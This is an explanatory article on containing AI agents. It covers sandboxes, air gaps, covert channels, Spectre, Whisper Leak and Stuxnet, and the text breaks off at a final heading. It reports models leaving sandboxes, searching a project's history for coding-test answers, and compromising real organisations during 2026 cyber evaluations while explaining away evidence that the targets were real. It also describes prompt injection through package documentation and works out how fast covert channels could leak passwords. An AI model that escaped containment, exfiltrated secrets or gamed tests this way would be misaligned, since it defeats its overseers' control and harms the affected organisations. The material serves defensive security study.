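# Containment of AI systems: sandboxes, air gaps and the boundary between data and code

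## What it means to contain a program

In computer security, containment means limiting what a program can read, change and communicate with, whatever the program tries to do. Operators have long contained code they have no reason to trust, such as a customer's program on a rented server. They now also contain AI agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it execute commands, edit files or use a network.

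A developer might ask an agent to fix a program that crashes on certain dates. The agent has to read the source files, run the program to reproduce the crash, and download a newer version of a software package, a bundle of published code that the program depends on. All of this normally happens in a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files, programs and networks the code inside it can reach. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), coding agents like OpenAI's Codex run each task in a separate cloud sandbox with its own copy of the files, network limits and a resource quota, so that one task can't contaminate the next.

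The model itself usually runs outside the sandbox. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which presents the sandboxes that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test models, describes a controlling program that also stays outside and sends commands into the sandbox at the model's request. The sandbox therefore confines the execution of those commands.

### From shared kernel to air gap

When the agent runs the crashing program, the operating system starts a process. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a process as a running program with its own memory, open files and network ports. One process can't normally read another's memory. But an ordinary process has the permissions of the user who started it, so the agent's test run could read or delete private letters on the developer's laptop.

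Anything a process does beyond plain computation goes through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and grants or refuses programs' requests, known as system calls. The simplest sandbox is a short list of the calls a process may make. *The AGI Containment Problem*, a slide deck from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, describes the strictest Linux version, in which a program gives up the ability to open files and can only read, write and close the ones it already has open. The repair job could not run under that restriction. A looser list has to be tailored to each program, and one loose enough for most programs exposes most of the kernel, according to the documentation of gVisor, an open-source sandbox. Because the same kernel enforces the restrictions and serves the requests, a flaw in how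 it handles any permitted call may be enough to let a program take over the host.

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system that still shares the host's kernel. According to *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), the container's image holds the application's own executables and libraries, and the host's kernel supplies everything else. In a container, the agent would see the project's files but not the developer's letters. When Google Cloud introduced gVisor, it said that traditional Linux containers are not sandboxes, because programs in them make system calls directly to the host kernel like any other program.

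A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. The hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. By NIST's definition, it gives each one virtual versions of the processor, memory, network and storage. If the agent's code took over its virtual machine's kernel, the hypervisor would still separate it from the host. A virtual machine requires booting a second operating system and setting aside memory in advance. gVisor, which falls between the two arrangements, is an ordinary program that imitates a kernel and answers the sandboxed code's system calls itself. An attacker would have to defeat both the imitation and the real kernel, which have no code in common.

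Virtual machines are the strongest of these options on a shared computer, but security flaws in them turn up fairly often, according to MIRI's slides. The code inside also still runs on the host's processor, which makes side channels possible. These are unintended physical or timing effects from which an observer can infer information.

Isolating a program from its host does not restrict its network access, so a program in a virtual machine with a flawless hypervisor can still attack other computers if its internet connection is unrestricted. Egress controls limit where traffic leaving an environment, called egress, may go, often with an allowlist of the only permitted destinations. For the repair job, the allowlist might hold one entry, the registry that serves packages. UK AISI grades isolation separately for a model's tools, the host and the network, because an environment can be strict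 on one and lax on another.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and less trusted networks. Data crosses it only when a person carries it over, for instance on a USB drive, as TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* explains. The standard definition mentioned only physical connections, and Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a post to a mailing list on network security, quotes a proposal to add "or wirelessly". Behind an air gap our agent can't fetch its package, so the developer has to find the right version and bring it in by hand, then do the same again if that version turns out to need another package. MIRI predicts in its slides that developers will run all experiments on advanced AI on connected computers, because they have work to do, and will settle for routers that limit where messages can go.

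### What an agent can reach and what it tries to do

Every mechanism described so far limits what an agent can reach. Alignment training, the part of a model's training meant to give it acceptable aims and conduct, addresses what the agent tries to do. The two are easy to confuse because a model can behave well for months even in an insecure sandbox, while a secure one can prevent damage that the model would do elsewhere.

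Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, in which the company's engineers describe the sandboxes around its Claude models, distinguishes measures that shape what an agent "tends to do" from boundaries in its environment that limit what it can do. Training, written instructions and classifiers only make unwanted behaviour less likely. One classifier, a model that vets an agent's actions before they take effect, catches about 83% of what the company calls overeager behaviour, so roughly one such action in six gets through. With an environmental boundary, a password that never enters the sandbox can't leak out of it, regardless of why anyone wanted it.

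The separation is less clear than this suggests, because what an agent can reach depends partly on its skill at finding ways to reach it. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at achieving a goal by getting around restrictions "nobody thought to write down". A sandbox that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be inadequate for this year's, even if the sandbox hasn't changed.

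### Why outputs are the difficult part

A sandbox that let nothing out would be fairly easy to defend but useless, because the developer wants the repaired program back. That program will then run on the developer's own machine, with the developer's permissions, and perhaps later on customers' machines. However tightly the sandbox confined the agent while it worked, it does not restrict what the agent's code does after leaving.

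Even if the agent returns only a written explanation of the bug, that text will influence what the developer does next and may also affect the software that displays it. MIRI's slides use the example of a terminal, the text window in which programmers work: terminals treat certain sequences of characters as commands to move the cursor or change a colour, and faults in several of them have allowed displayed text to do much more. Pictures carry a similar risk if the software that decodes them has a flaw. Whether a file acts as data or as a program depends on the software that opens it, which the sandbox does not control.

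A download is also an output, because code in the sandbox has to send a request to get a package, and that request can carry information out.

In its slides, MIRI says a containing environment would have to run only the code its operators want, where they want it, and have no unexpected channels in or out. It would also need accurate logs, reliable alarms and a secure way to reset the system. The requirement about channels applies to network cables and also to covert channels, which are paths not meant for communication that a program inside uses to send information out. Of these requirements, the one about code is the hardest to maintain when the system produces useful outputs, because operators have far less control over what happens to those outputs than over what runs inside the sandbox.

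The US government's NIST glossary defines a system's *logical perimeter* as extending to all intended users, directly or indirectly connected, who receive its output "without a reliable human review by an appropriate authority". By that standard, a developer who accepts the repair unread has extended the sandbox's perimeter to the laptop and to every customer who installs the next release. According to the glossary, people commonly call the place of such a review an "air gap", a looser use of the term than the one above. A review limits the perimeter only if it is reliable. A careful programmer can review a ten-line repair, but it is much less clear that anyone reliably reviews ten thousand lines.

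### Three sources of trouble

A threat model is a statement of who or what might cause harm, how, and what the defender wants to protect. Anthropic sorts the risks from agents by whether they start with the user, the model, or an outside attacker. All three kinds can occur in the repair job.

The user may be careless or malicious. A developer who is tired of a failing security check may tell the agent to bypass it, or approve a destructive command without understanding it. Another user may ask it to repair a program designed for theft. Asking such users to confirm each step does little good, since they are the source of the problem.

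Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that no one asked for. Anthropic says it has seen Claude models leave a sandbox "helpfully" to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. A model can do either without hostility, just by pursuing its assigned goal narrowly. In the repair job, an agent that can't download its package might go looking for someone's login details. Better training helps most directly with this kind of problem.

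An outside attacker may act through a model that has no bad aims and is working for a user who has done nothing wrong. In prompt injection, the package's documentation might contain a sentence addressed to any agent that reads it, which the model then follows as if the developer had written it. Conventional operating systems offer limited help because the attacker's sentence and the developer's request end up in the same context, the text from which the model works. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* points out that operating systems keep each process's memory separate, whereas an agent's tools all put their results into the same context. The agents it examined had no deliberate policy for keeping those results apart.

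Real cases don't always fit one category. For example, an attacker can persuade an employee to paste a prepared prompt into an agent, so that the hostile instruction comes from a legitimate user. This is a good reason to put barriers in the environment first, as Anthropic recommends, because a barrier that keeps login details out of the agent's reach works even when no one knows who is responsible.

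A sandbox protects only what is outside it. gVisor's documentation warns that an attacker who takes over a program inside a sandbox still has whatever access the operators gave that sandbox. A coding agent, for example, needs permission to edit the developer's source code, and the same permission lets it ruin that code.

How strong the barriers should be depends on which of these problems the operator expects. In August 2025, UK AISI said its main concern was agents damaging infrastructure by accident, though it was increasingly running tests of deliberate escape. A year later, ranking accidents above deliberate escape seemed outdated.

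### Escapes and open paths

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, nine days apart, that their models had got into the systems of real organisations during cyber evaluations, which test how well a model finds and exploits security weaknesses and are usually run with some safeguards switched off. The two disclosures describe different kinds of failure.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026), drawing on OpenAI's own account, reports that the company's models had no direct internet access in their test environment but got out through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied software packages. This was an escape, meaning that the models defeated a barrier that was in place and switched on. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the other case, in which a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the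 machines connected to the internet. This was an open path, a connection left available by mistake or by choice, so the models had no barrier to defeat. The prompt told them they had no internet access, but a statement in a prompt can affect only what a model believes and tries, not whether the machine is connected.

Press reports soon blurred this distinction. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies*, wrote that the models "broke free from the sandbox" but, in the same sentence, attributed this to a misunderstanding that had enabled internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) had correctly reported the day before that the environment had been online all along. Even for the OpenAI case, *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) objects to the phrase "escaped virtual containment"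 because it compresses several distinct boundary failures into one.

An escape and an accidental open path need different remedies. After an escape, the operators have to repair the flaw and ask whether that type of barrier is strong enough for that model. After an accidental open path, they need someone to check the connections before the next test starts, because a better hypervisor would not have prevented the problem. An escape also shows that a model can defeat a particular barrier, whereas an open path is no evidence either way. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) is right to warn that the two companies' records together cannot be used to estimate the probability of escape or to rank whose models are safer.

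The open path explains what the models could reach, but it does not excuse their conduct. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, a distinction in which it had an obvious interest. In September it took much of this back in a longer assessment. The company still believed that none of it would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. But it now judged the models' conduct misaligned in its own right, because they had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm for the sake of the exercise.

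Not all incidents fall neatly on one side. OpenAI's models escaped through a service that let code in the sandbox obtain packages, which the repair job also needs to do. The operators had deliberately allowed one kind of traffic, but a flaw let other traffic through. In another case, which Anthropic recounts from its own products, the sandbox worked exactly as designed, but a user's files still left through a destination on the allowlist. The company's engineers now treat every entry on such a list as permission to use any function available at that address.

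## Lampson's confinement problem and leaks through shared hardware

The worry that a program will send data out through a connection it is allowed to use is older than the internet. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, gave it its current name in the three-page *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973).

Lampson imagined a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called a service, on private data. A service that calculates income tax, for example, needs the customer's salary records, but the customer can't inspect its code because the code is the owner's trade secret. If the service gets the tax wrong, the customer can use the wrong answer as evidence when asking for a refund, but if it passes the salaries to its owner, the customer will probably never find out.

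Lampson wanted a guarantee that "any program, if confined, will be unable to leak data", so nobody would have to read the tax program first. He did not require every program to work under confinement, and he accepted that the system might stop a program that tried to escape.

### Files, bills and the load on the machine

In the simplest leak, the service stores the salaries and returns them the next time its owner runs it. Lampson therefore required a confined program to be memoryless, meaning it can't keep information from one call to the next. An operator can arrange this fairly easily by deleting an agent's sandbox after every task.

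A memoryless program can still leak while it runs. Lampson's storage channels are places where the service can write and someone outside can read. The service might leave a file in its owner's directory, or create a temporary file that the owner reads before the system deletes it. Lampson's less obvious example uses the fact that some systems prevent anyone from writing to a file while another program has it open for reading. The service can leak one bit without writing anything, by either opening a file for reading or leaving it closed, and its owner learns which by trying to write to the file.

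Legitimate channels are outputs that the service's owner is supposed to get. Lampson's example is the bill. The owner must have a copy, and the service could encode a salary in the amount or the itemisation. Restricting the form of bills reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

The last category is covert channels, such as the program's effect on the machine's load. If the tax program alternates between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk, every other program on the machine slows down and speeds up with it. The owner can read this signal by running a second program that times itself. Other users add noise, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable encoding would get the message through as long as the effect wasn't zero.

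The US criteria of the 1980s drew the boundaries differently from Lampson, counting the trick with the open file as covert too and dividing covert channels into storage and timing channels. A more important distinction for containment is between covert channels, which a program uses to send information deliberately, and side channels, through which an observer learns from a program that is only doing its job. The same physical effect can serve as either, so a designer who has protected a program against eavesdroppers may still have to stop it from deliberately sending the strongest signal it can.

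### Why the supervisor has to be trusted

Lampson's first rule for confinement, total isolation, was that the confined program may not call any other program, but he called this "quite impractical". A program that reads a file does so by calling the supervisor, roughly today's kernel. Even a program that asks for nothing causes the supervisor to act, such as when it moves some of the program's memory to disk or gives another program a turn on the processor. The open file and the machine's load show that these calls can leak information, but a rule strict enough to stop them would also stop most useful programs.

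His replacement, transitivity, allows calls but extends the confinement to any untrusted program called. If the tax program calls a currency converter that the customer does not trust, the converter must be confined too. The rule can't apply to the supervisor, because the supervisor does the confining, so the customer has to trust it not to leak the data or help a confined program leak it. This makes the supervisor a trusted component, which is a part of the system outside the confinement that must behave correctly for the confinement to hold. The shared package service through which OpenAI's models got out in 2026 was also a trusted component.

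The supervisor deserves that trust only if whoever writes it has listed and blocked every channel through it, and Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. He asked readers to accept his examples as a sufficient list for the sake of argument. This is the weakest step in the note, as he more or less admitted.

Lampson did have remedies for the channels on his list. When someone else wants to write to a file the tax program is using, the supervisor can give the program a private copy, so that the writer notices nothing. Masking, his rule for the other two kinds of channel, lets the customer decide what goes into them. The customer would work out the bill from published prices, as companies do with purchase orders, and the supervisor would slow the program down or add pointless disk accesses until the load matched the customer's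 specification. This could waste machine resources, so a customer willing to accept some leakage could settle for a limit on the capacity of the covert channels. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy later took these rules as a starting point for confining advanced AI.

### A definition of no leakage

Lampson's rules address particular routes by which information can leak. In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Goguen and Meseguer instead defined the result a secure system should achieve, which they called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see.

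To make this exact, they treated a computer as an abstract machine that takes commands from users, changes its state and returns outputs. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, written for the US government, puts the definition compactly. Let w be any sequence of inputs to the machine that ends with an input from Y, and let Y(w) be the output that Y then receives. Let w/X be the same sequence with all of X's inputs deleted. X is noninterfering with Y if, for every such w,

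Y(w) = Y(w/X).

In the example of the open file, X is the tax service and Y is its owner. X opens the file for reading, then Y tries to write to it and fails. If we delete X's input and rerun the sequence, Y's write succeeds. The two outputs differ, so X interferes with Y, even though no salary record has moved. With Lampson's remedy of a private copy, Y's write succeeds whether or not X opens the file, so this sequence satisfies the definition.

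The definition covers the whole history of inputs, so a service that waits a thousand steps before signaling still violates it. Checking every possible history would be infeasible, but Goguen and Meseguer proved in 1984 that checking single steps is enough. Two states are equivalent for Y if Y could not tell them apart, now or later. X is noninterfering with Y exactly when each input from X leaves the machine in a state equivalent, for Y, to the state before that input.

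Goguen and Meseguer also wanted to do without the trusted component. They thought it "unnecessarily dangerous" to exempt any subsystem from the rules, and proposed specifying precisely what each one may do, then proving that it does no more. Their framework allows for useful work, because a policy can allow two groups to communicate only through a particular set of commands. But such a policy doesn't restrict what the groups send through those commands, which is also the problem with a coding agent's package requests.

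SRI, the research institute where the two developed the idea, credits it with giving military security policies a formal basis. Applying it to a whole operating system was difficult. According to Gligor, the analysis required a formal specification and was impractical to do by hand for a large system, and no automated tool in 1993 could handle one. It suited the separation of individual processes better than it suited kernels, which have many shared variables.

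A proof about an abstract machine may also miss ways that a real machine leaks information. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that their model's output function contained all the information the system gives its users. They added in parentheses that users could presumably learn things in other ways, which they did not try to describe. If the model leaves out how long an answer takes, the proof doesn't cover leaks through timing.

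### The leakage that US evaluators accepted

In August 1983, the US Department of Defense published criteria for evaluating which computers were secure enough to hold secrets, and it made them a departmental standard in December 1985. Their section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* describes many slow channels as "deeply ingrained in the system design" and sets rough limits on their acceptable bandwidth, in bits per second.

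A leak rate above 100 bits a second was considered high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it leaked data as fast as a terminal could print it. A rate below one bit a second was acceptable in most settings. Where possible, the system was supposed to be able to record any use of channels faster than one bit every ten seconds.

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* points out that a covert channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, which is partly why these channels are hard to remove. For example, a system has to return an error when a table is full, so one program can signal another by filling the table on purpose. Gligor calculates that one such table in Secure Xenix, a hardened version of Unix, could carry about 48 bits a second between two programs, while a channel that used directories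 carried about half a bit a second.

Some channels can be closed with little overhead. Unix systems used to number new processes consecutively, so a program could tell from a gap in the numbers whether another had just started one. This channel could carry 10 to 500 bits a second, and assigning the numbers at random cuts that to almost nothing with almost no overhead. To disrupt timing channels, one system blurred the clock that programs see, which slowed it by 5 or 6%. Recording the use of channels was less helpful than the guideline suggests, since the calls involved are often the same ones that innocent programs make. The sender can also encrypt the data first, so an investigator who finds the channel still can't tell what went through it.

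Gligor criticized the numerical limits, which no particular policy justified. He considered a system that processes 10,000 satellite images and has a covert channel of 10,000 bits a second, a hundred times the "high" rate. Each image would take about 200 seconds to leak, so less than 0.2% of the collection could leak in an hour, and he thought the threat negligible. He then considered a system that generates 64-bit encryption keys, each valid for an eight-hour session. A channel of 0.1 bits a second, too slow to require action under the guideline, would leak a key in under eleven minutes.

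### How much a slow channel can carry

Noise slows a channel further, and information theory gives the exact limit. Suppose a confined program can signal to an accomplice outside ten times a second by making the machine slightly busier or less busy, and the accomplice misreads 40% of the signals, compared with 50% if he were guessing.

The accomplice could ask for repeats, but if the program sends every bit five times and the accomplice takes the majority, the error rate falls only from 40% to about 32%. Reducing it to 1% takes roughly 130 repeats, which slows the channel to one bit every thirteen seconds. Moitra (2022) explains in *Error Correction and Shannon's Noisy Coding Theorem*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that most scientists thought this kind of loss unavoidable until 1948. Claude Shannon then proved that cleverer codes, which spread each message over a long block of signals, can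 make errors as rare as the sender likes at any rate below a fixed capacity, and that no code can do this above it.

For a channel that flips each bit independently with probability p, the capacity per signal is 1 − H(p), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H(p) measures, in bits, how uncertain the receiver is about whether a signal got flipped. With no errors it is 0 and every signal carries a full bit. At p = 0.5 it is 1, and nothing gets through. In our case

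H(0.4) ≈ 0.529 + 0.442 = 0.971,

so each signal carries about 0.029 bits. Ten signals a second give 0.29 bits a second, or about 25,000 bits a day, which is 3 kilobytes. That is a page or so of plain text. It is also a ceiling: Shannon's proof shows that good codes exist without supplying one that is practical to use.

A random password of twelve keyboard characters contains about 79 bits, so this slow channel could carry one in four and a half minutes. A 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of an hour. Stealing a large language model would take far longer, because a thief would need its weights, the numbers that training produces, to run a copy. A trillion weights stored in one byte each come to eight trillion bits, which would take around 870,000 years to send, or about 2,500 years at the Pentagon's "high" rate of 100 bits a second.

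Limiting bandwidth therefore protects large secrets such as model weights well, but does almost nothing for short ones such as passwords. A short secret may also give an attacker a faster way to get a large one. If the password belongs to an account that can download the weights, four and a half minutes of leakage may be enough to obtain them.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design that let programs read data the operating system had correctly barred them from accessing.

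A modern processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and a single value can take several hundred clock cycles to arrive. To avoid idling, it guesses what the program will do next and carries on. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results and returns to where it was. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, explain that designers had assumed such mistakes were harmless for security because the processor undoes them. But data fetched by mistake can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used values, and a program can detect those traces because cached data arrives sooner. In Goguen and Meseguer's terms, this difference in timing was an output missing from the model of the processor.

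Spectre makes another program speculatively execute instructions that it would never run in correct operation, which leaves traces of that program's secrets. No permission check fails, because the victim program is allowed to read the data. The attack somewhat blurs the distinction between covert and side channels, since it turns an innocent program into a sender, and Kocher and colleagues use both terms. They confirmed the flaw on Intel and AMD processors and on ARM designs in mobile phones, and listed the separation of processes and containers among the protections whose assumptions it violates.

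Meltdown was a more direct attack, in which an ordinary program on an affected processor could briefly work with data from the kernel's memory before the permission check took effect. Because the kernel usually keeps a map of all the machine's memory, this exposed the entire physical memory on Linux and Apple's OS X and a large fraction of it on Windows, according to *Meltdown* (2018). A later article with the same title, by Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, reports that the flaw affected some processors from Intel, IBM and ARM. The researchers warned on their public page, *Meltdown and Spectre*, that one customer on a rented server might be able to steal another's data, depending on how the provider had set up its machines.

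Keeping a password out of the sandbox is therefore not enough on a shared processor with such a flaw, because code inside the sandbox might still read it. The code would also need a channel to send the password out, but the calculation above shows that even a very poor one would be enough.

Meltdown had an effective patch. Operating systems had kept the kernel's memory mapped into every process, though programs were not allowed to read it, because this made switching between program and kernel faster. The patch removes that mapping, so Meltdown can't read the kernel's memory, but switching is somewhat slower. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) recounts that the technique already existed and that its inventors had meant it to stop a different side channel. It does not help against Spectre. Kocher and colleagues thought that sound solutions to Spectre would need changes to processors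 themselves.

Web browsers were particularly exposed because they run code from any site the user visits. Chrome used to put pages from different sites in the same process and rely on its own software to keep them apart. Spectre meant that a malicious page could read another site's data even if the browser had no bugs. Google responded by giving every site its own process, which took almost 450,000 lines of code. Its engineers had begun the project for other reasons, but Spectre made it urgent. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) report in *Site Isolation* that the change increased Chrome's memory use by 9 to 13% and page load time by less than 2.25%. Google (2018) said that makers of other major browsers were working on similar separation.

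Site isolation moves the secrets into another process, so it relies on the operating system and the processor to keep the processes apart. Reis and colleagues say it isn't sufficient without fixes to both. It also leaves some material unprotected, such as images, because the web lets one site include another's images in its pages.

The remaining option is to stop sharing hardware. In 1993, Gligor described a version in which programs may run at the same time only if they have the same security level. This closes timing channels between levels, but when every waiting program has a different level, all but one of the processors sit idle. Operators who reserve a whole machine for one customer make a similar tradeoff, since they pay for capacity they don't use. A dedicated machine also doesn't help if the operator keeps login details on it alongside the untrusted code.

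### Reading the topic of an encrypted conversation

Separate hardware also doesn't prevent leaks through network traffic. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested 28 language models and could often identify the topic of a user's question from the encrypted traffic alone. This was possible even though the encryption worked as intended, because chatbots send their answers in small pieces as the model produces them, and encryption hides the text of each piece but not its size or timing.

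*Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an experiment by two Microsoft researchers. They chose one topic, the legality of money laundering, and generated 100 versions of a question about it. They mixed the resulting conversations with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing. For many models, the best classifier scored above 98%, where 100% means finding every target conversation and flagging no others.

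More realistically, an observer might watch 10,000 conversations of which only one is about the topic. Even a 1% false alarm rate would then produce about a hundred false alarms alongside the one real hit. Microsoft estimates that for many of the models, an observer could catch between 5 and 50% of the conversations on the topic with no false alarms. The company acknowledges that it projected this from a fairly small set of test data, and the estimate covers only a single topic that the observer picked in advance. That might still be enough for a government looking for people who ask about a particular protest.

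Other researchers had already found related leaks in 2024. Microsoft's list includes one that, like Spectre, comes from a shortcut taken for speed. Some services keep a shared cache and reuse work they did for an earlier request, so a fast reply can reveal that somebody has recently asked something similar.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had all deployed defences by the time Microsoft published. OpenAI's defence, which Microsoft copied for Azure, adds a random amount of meaningless text to each piece so that its size no longer reveals the length of the words. This is much like the pointless disk accesses Lampson suggested adding in 1973. The vendors introduced the padding to protect users, but it should also hinder a model that tried to signal to an eavesdropper by varying the length of its words.

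iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack in practice. Microsoft says its own fix has weakened the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk. CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic* reported that none of the defences the researchers tested removed the leak completely, and that one, which sends fake pieces of data among the real ones, multiplied network traffic by up to three.

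## Stuxnet and the limits of air gaps

An air gap removes every network connection between the isolated computers and the outside, so an eavesdropper has no encrypted chatbot traffic to study. Nobody can attack the computers over the internet or steer software already running on them, and that software can't send data out over a network. But an air gap doesn't control what people carry in and out of the building.

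Governments use air gaps for classified networks, and operators of power stations and factories use them for industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery. In such plants, small, specialised computers called programmable logic controllers control the motors and valves. According to the *Stuxnet Dossier*, a 2011 analysis by the antivirus company Symantec, engineers often program these controllers from Windows computers that have no connection to the internet or even to the plant's internal network.

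Stuxnet, a worm that security companies discovered in the summer of 2010, reached computers of this kind. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Stuxnet searched for computers used to program one particular industrial system, changed the code on that system's controllers so that the machinery would damage itself, and hid the changes. Its probable target was the plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of fast-spinning machines called centrifuges enrich uranium.

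### What the infection logs show

Every copy of Stuxnet carried a log of the computers it had passed through. By February 2011 Symantec had collected 3,280 copies and traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) named all five, some with more confidence than others. Four were companies that build or service industrial automation systems. The fifth was most likely Kala Electric, the main manufacturer of Iran's centrifuges.

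According to *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (Grooten, 2014), a Symantec researcher concluded from the logs that every infection had started outside the plant. Early stories had suggested instead that Stuxnet escaped from Natanz and then spread around the world. Most of the later spread came from one of the four automation companies. Kaspersky believes that the worm passed from there to Iran's largest steel maker, which had connections to dozens of other enterprises. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted around 100,000 infected computers, about 60% of them in Iran.

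The damage at Natanz is less certain. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, noted that this model of centrifuge often broke anyway, but that more had failed than expected and Stuxnet could have been the cause. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported on their follow-up from two months later, which put the loss at about 1,000 of 9,000 machines and noted that Iran had kept stockpiling enriched uranium. As late as 2014, Kaspersky wrote that nobody knew for certain which site the attackers had aimed at. However, an older version of Stuxnet that Symantec analysed would have closed valves in the Natanz plant specifically, so there is little doubt about that version's target.

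### The disputed last step

No public evidence shows how Stuxnet got into the plant. Symantec speculated that a contractor or an insider may have brought the worm in, knowingly or not, perhaps on a removable drive.

How Stuxnet reached the first five organisations it infected is disputed. Symantec thought that someone had plugged a single infected USB key into three computers at one of them. Kaspersky noticed that the first infection of 2009 happened within hours of the worm's creation, and argued that a USB stick could not have reached the victim so quickly. This argument depends on the clocks of two computers, and Symantec had already warned that wrong clocks or time zones might distort such intervals.

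Two press investigations describe an agent inside Natanz. In *Revealed*, Zetter and Modderkolk (2019) cited intelligence sources who said that an Iranian engineer recruited by the Dutch intelligence service had posed as a mechanic to enter the plant and had helped deliver the malware. In January 2024 the newspaper de Volkskrant identified a Dutch engineer instead, and one of its sources said the malware had been on a water pump that he installed. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian* quotes Ralph Langner, who had analysed Stuxnet in depth, as objecting that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA, told de Volkskrant that he could not confirm the pump story because the information was still classified. Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* adds that the Dutch role is uncertain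 and that the engineer may not have known what he was carrying.

The press accounts may be consistent with the logs, because they concern different years. The agent's work supposedly took place by 2007, and Symantec dates the older version of Stuxnet to November 2007 at the latest. That version spread only through the project files that engineers use to program controllers. The five organisations received later versions, in 2009 and 2010. But every account depends on someone with ordinary business at the plant.

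The air gap did make the attack harder. The attackers could not count on controlling the worm once it was inside, so they had to build in everything it needed. Symantec estimated that they would have needed the plant's design documents in advance, a replica of its equipment for testing, and five to ten core developers for perhaps six months. An AI agent inside an air gap would be less handicapped, because it could study its surroundings and change its plan without contacting anyone.

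### Why people and files keep crossing the gap

Natanz could not have refused all deliveries. An isolated plant still needs spare parts, software fixes and new controller programs, as well as specialists to install them. Its managers also need production figures, which somebody has to bring out of the plant.

Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* quotes Langner's explanation of how the attackers got into the plant. They infected contractors, whose security was weaker than the plant's, instead of getting through "15 firewalls, three data diodes, and an intrusion detection system". The contractors eventually carried their laptops and USB sticks inside, so the plant's security depended on theirs.

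Better security practices might not have helped much at the time. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet* describes a study in which researchers from three security firms simulated a plant network with all the best practices of 2009 and early 2010, then checked those practices against each route Stuxnet used. They concluded that operators could not really prevent such an attack.

### Defences for the crossings

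A data diode is a link that can physically carry data in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other. A power station can use one to send readings to its head office, and an attacker at head office cannot send anything back through it. An intelligence agency can use one to import public documents without letting secrets out through it.

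A diode doesn't filter the data it carries. The power station's link could still leak secrets, and the agency's link could still bring in malware. Stuxnet needed no reply from its makers, so an inward diode would not have stopped it. The receiver also can't confirm that data arrived, so the sender has to include enough redundancy to survive errors. The larger difficulty for AI is that useful work requires data to travel both ways. An agent that gets its task through an inward diode needs another route for its answer, and two diodes pointing in opposite directions make an ordinary two-way connection, whose safety depends on whatever filters the traffic.

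Many sites have a station at the entrance for inspecting removable media. Staff use a separate computer to scan a visitor's drive, usually with several antivirus programs, and then copy the approved files to a drive that belongs to the site. This stops known malware and keeps unfamiliar devices out of the isolated machines, but it is much weaker against new malware. The earliest sample of the later Stuxnet versions dates from June 2009, and no company reported the worm until June 2010. The first computer it infected in 2009 had Kaspersky's antivirus software on it. Checking digital signatures, which prove that a file comes from a named publisher, would not have been enough either, because the attackers had obtained the signing credentials of two real companies.

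File reconstruction avoids the need to recognise malware. Software takes an incoming file apart, keeps only the elements that a strict definition of the format permits, and writes a new file from them. A text document might keep its words and pictures but lose any embedded programs. This can stop a new attack if the attack depends on something the definition leaves out. The software has to read the hostile file first, so it becomes a trusted component, and a flaw in it could let the attack through.

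Reconstruction is also of little use when the permitted content consists of instructions. If the software removed all the code from a program update, nothing useful would be left. The same is true of the project files that carried the oldest known version of Stuxnet, because they contain instructions for controllers. Some AI model formats can also run code. Even plain text is a problem when a language model reads it, because a sentence that hijacks an agent is as well formed as any other.

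Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) address this last problem in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for AI developers. They would hold all external data that a model might read, including training data, prompts, code and images, in a physically separate staging area until automated detectors had cleared it, and quarantine whatever failed. They concede that the best available detectors are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Their detailed rules call for human review of material that the detectors flag or can't classify, but operators may review only a sample of it. A well-disguised attack could pass without anyone looking at it.

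### Models sold for isolated networks
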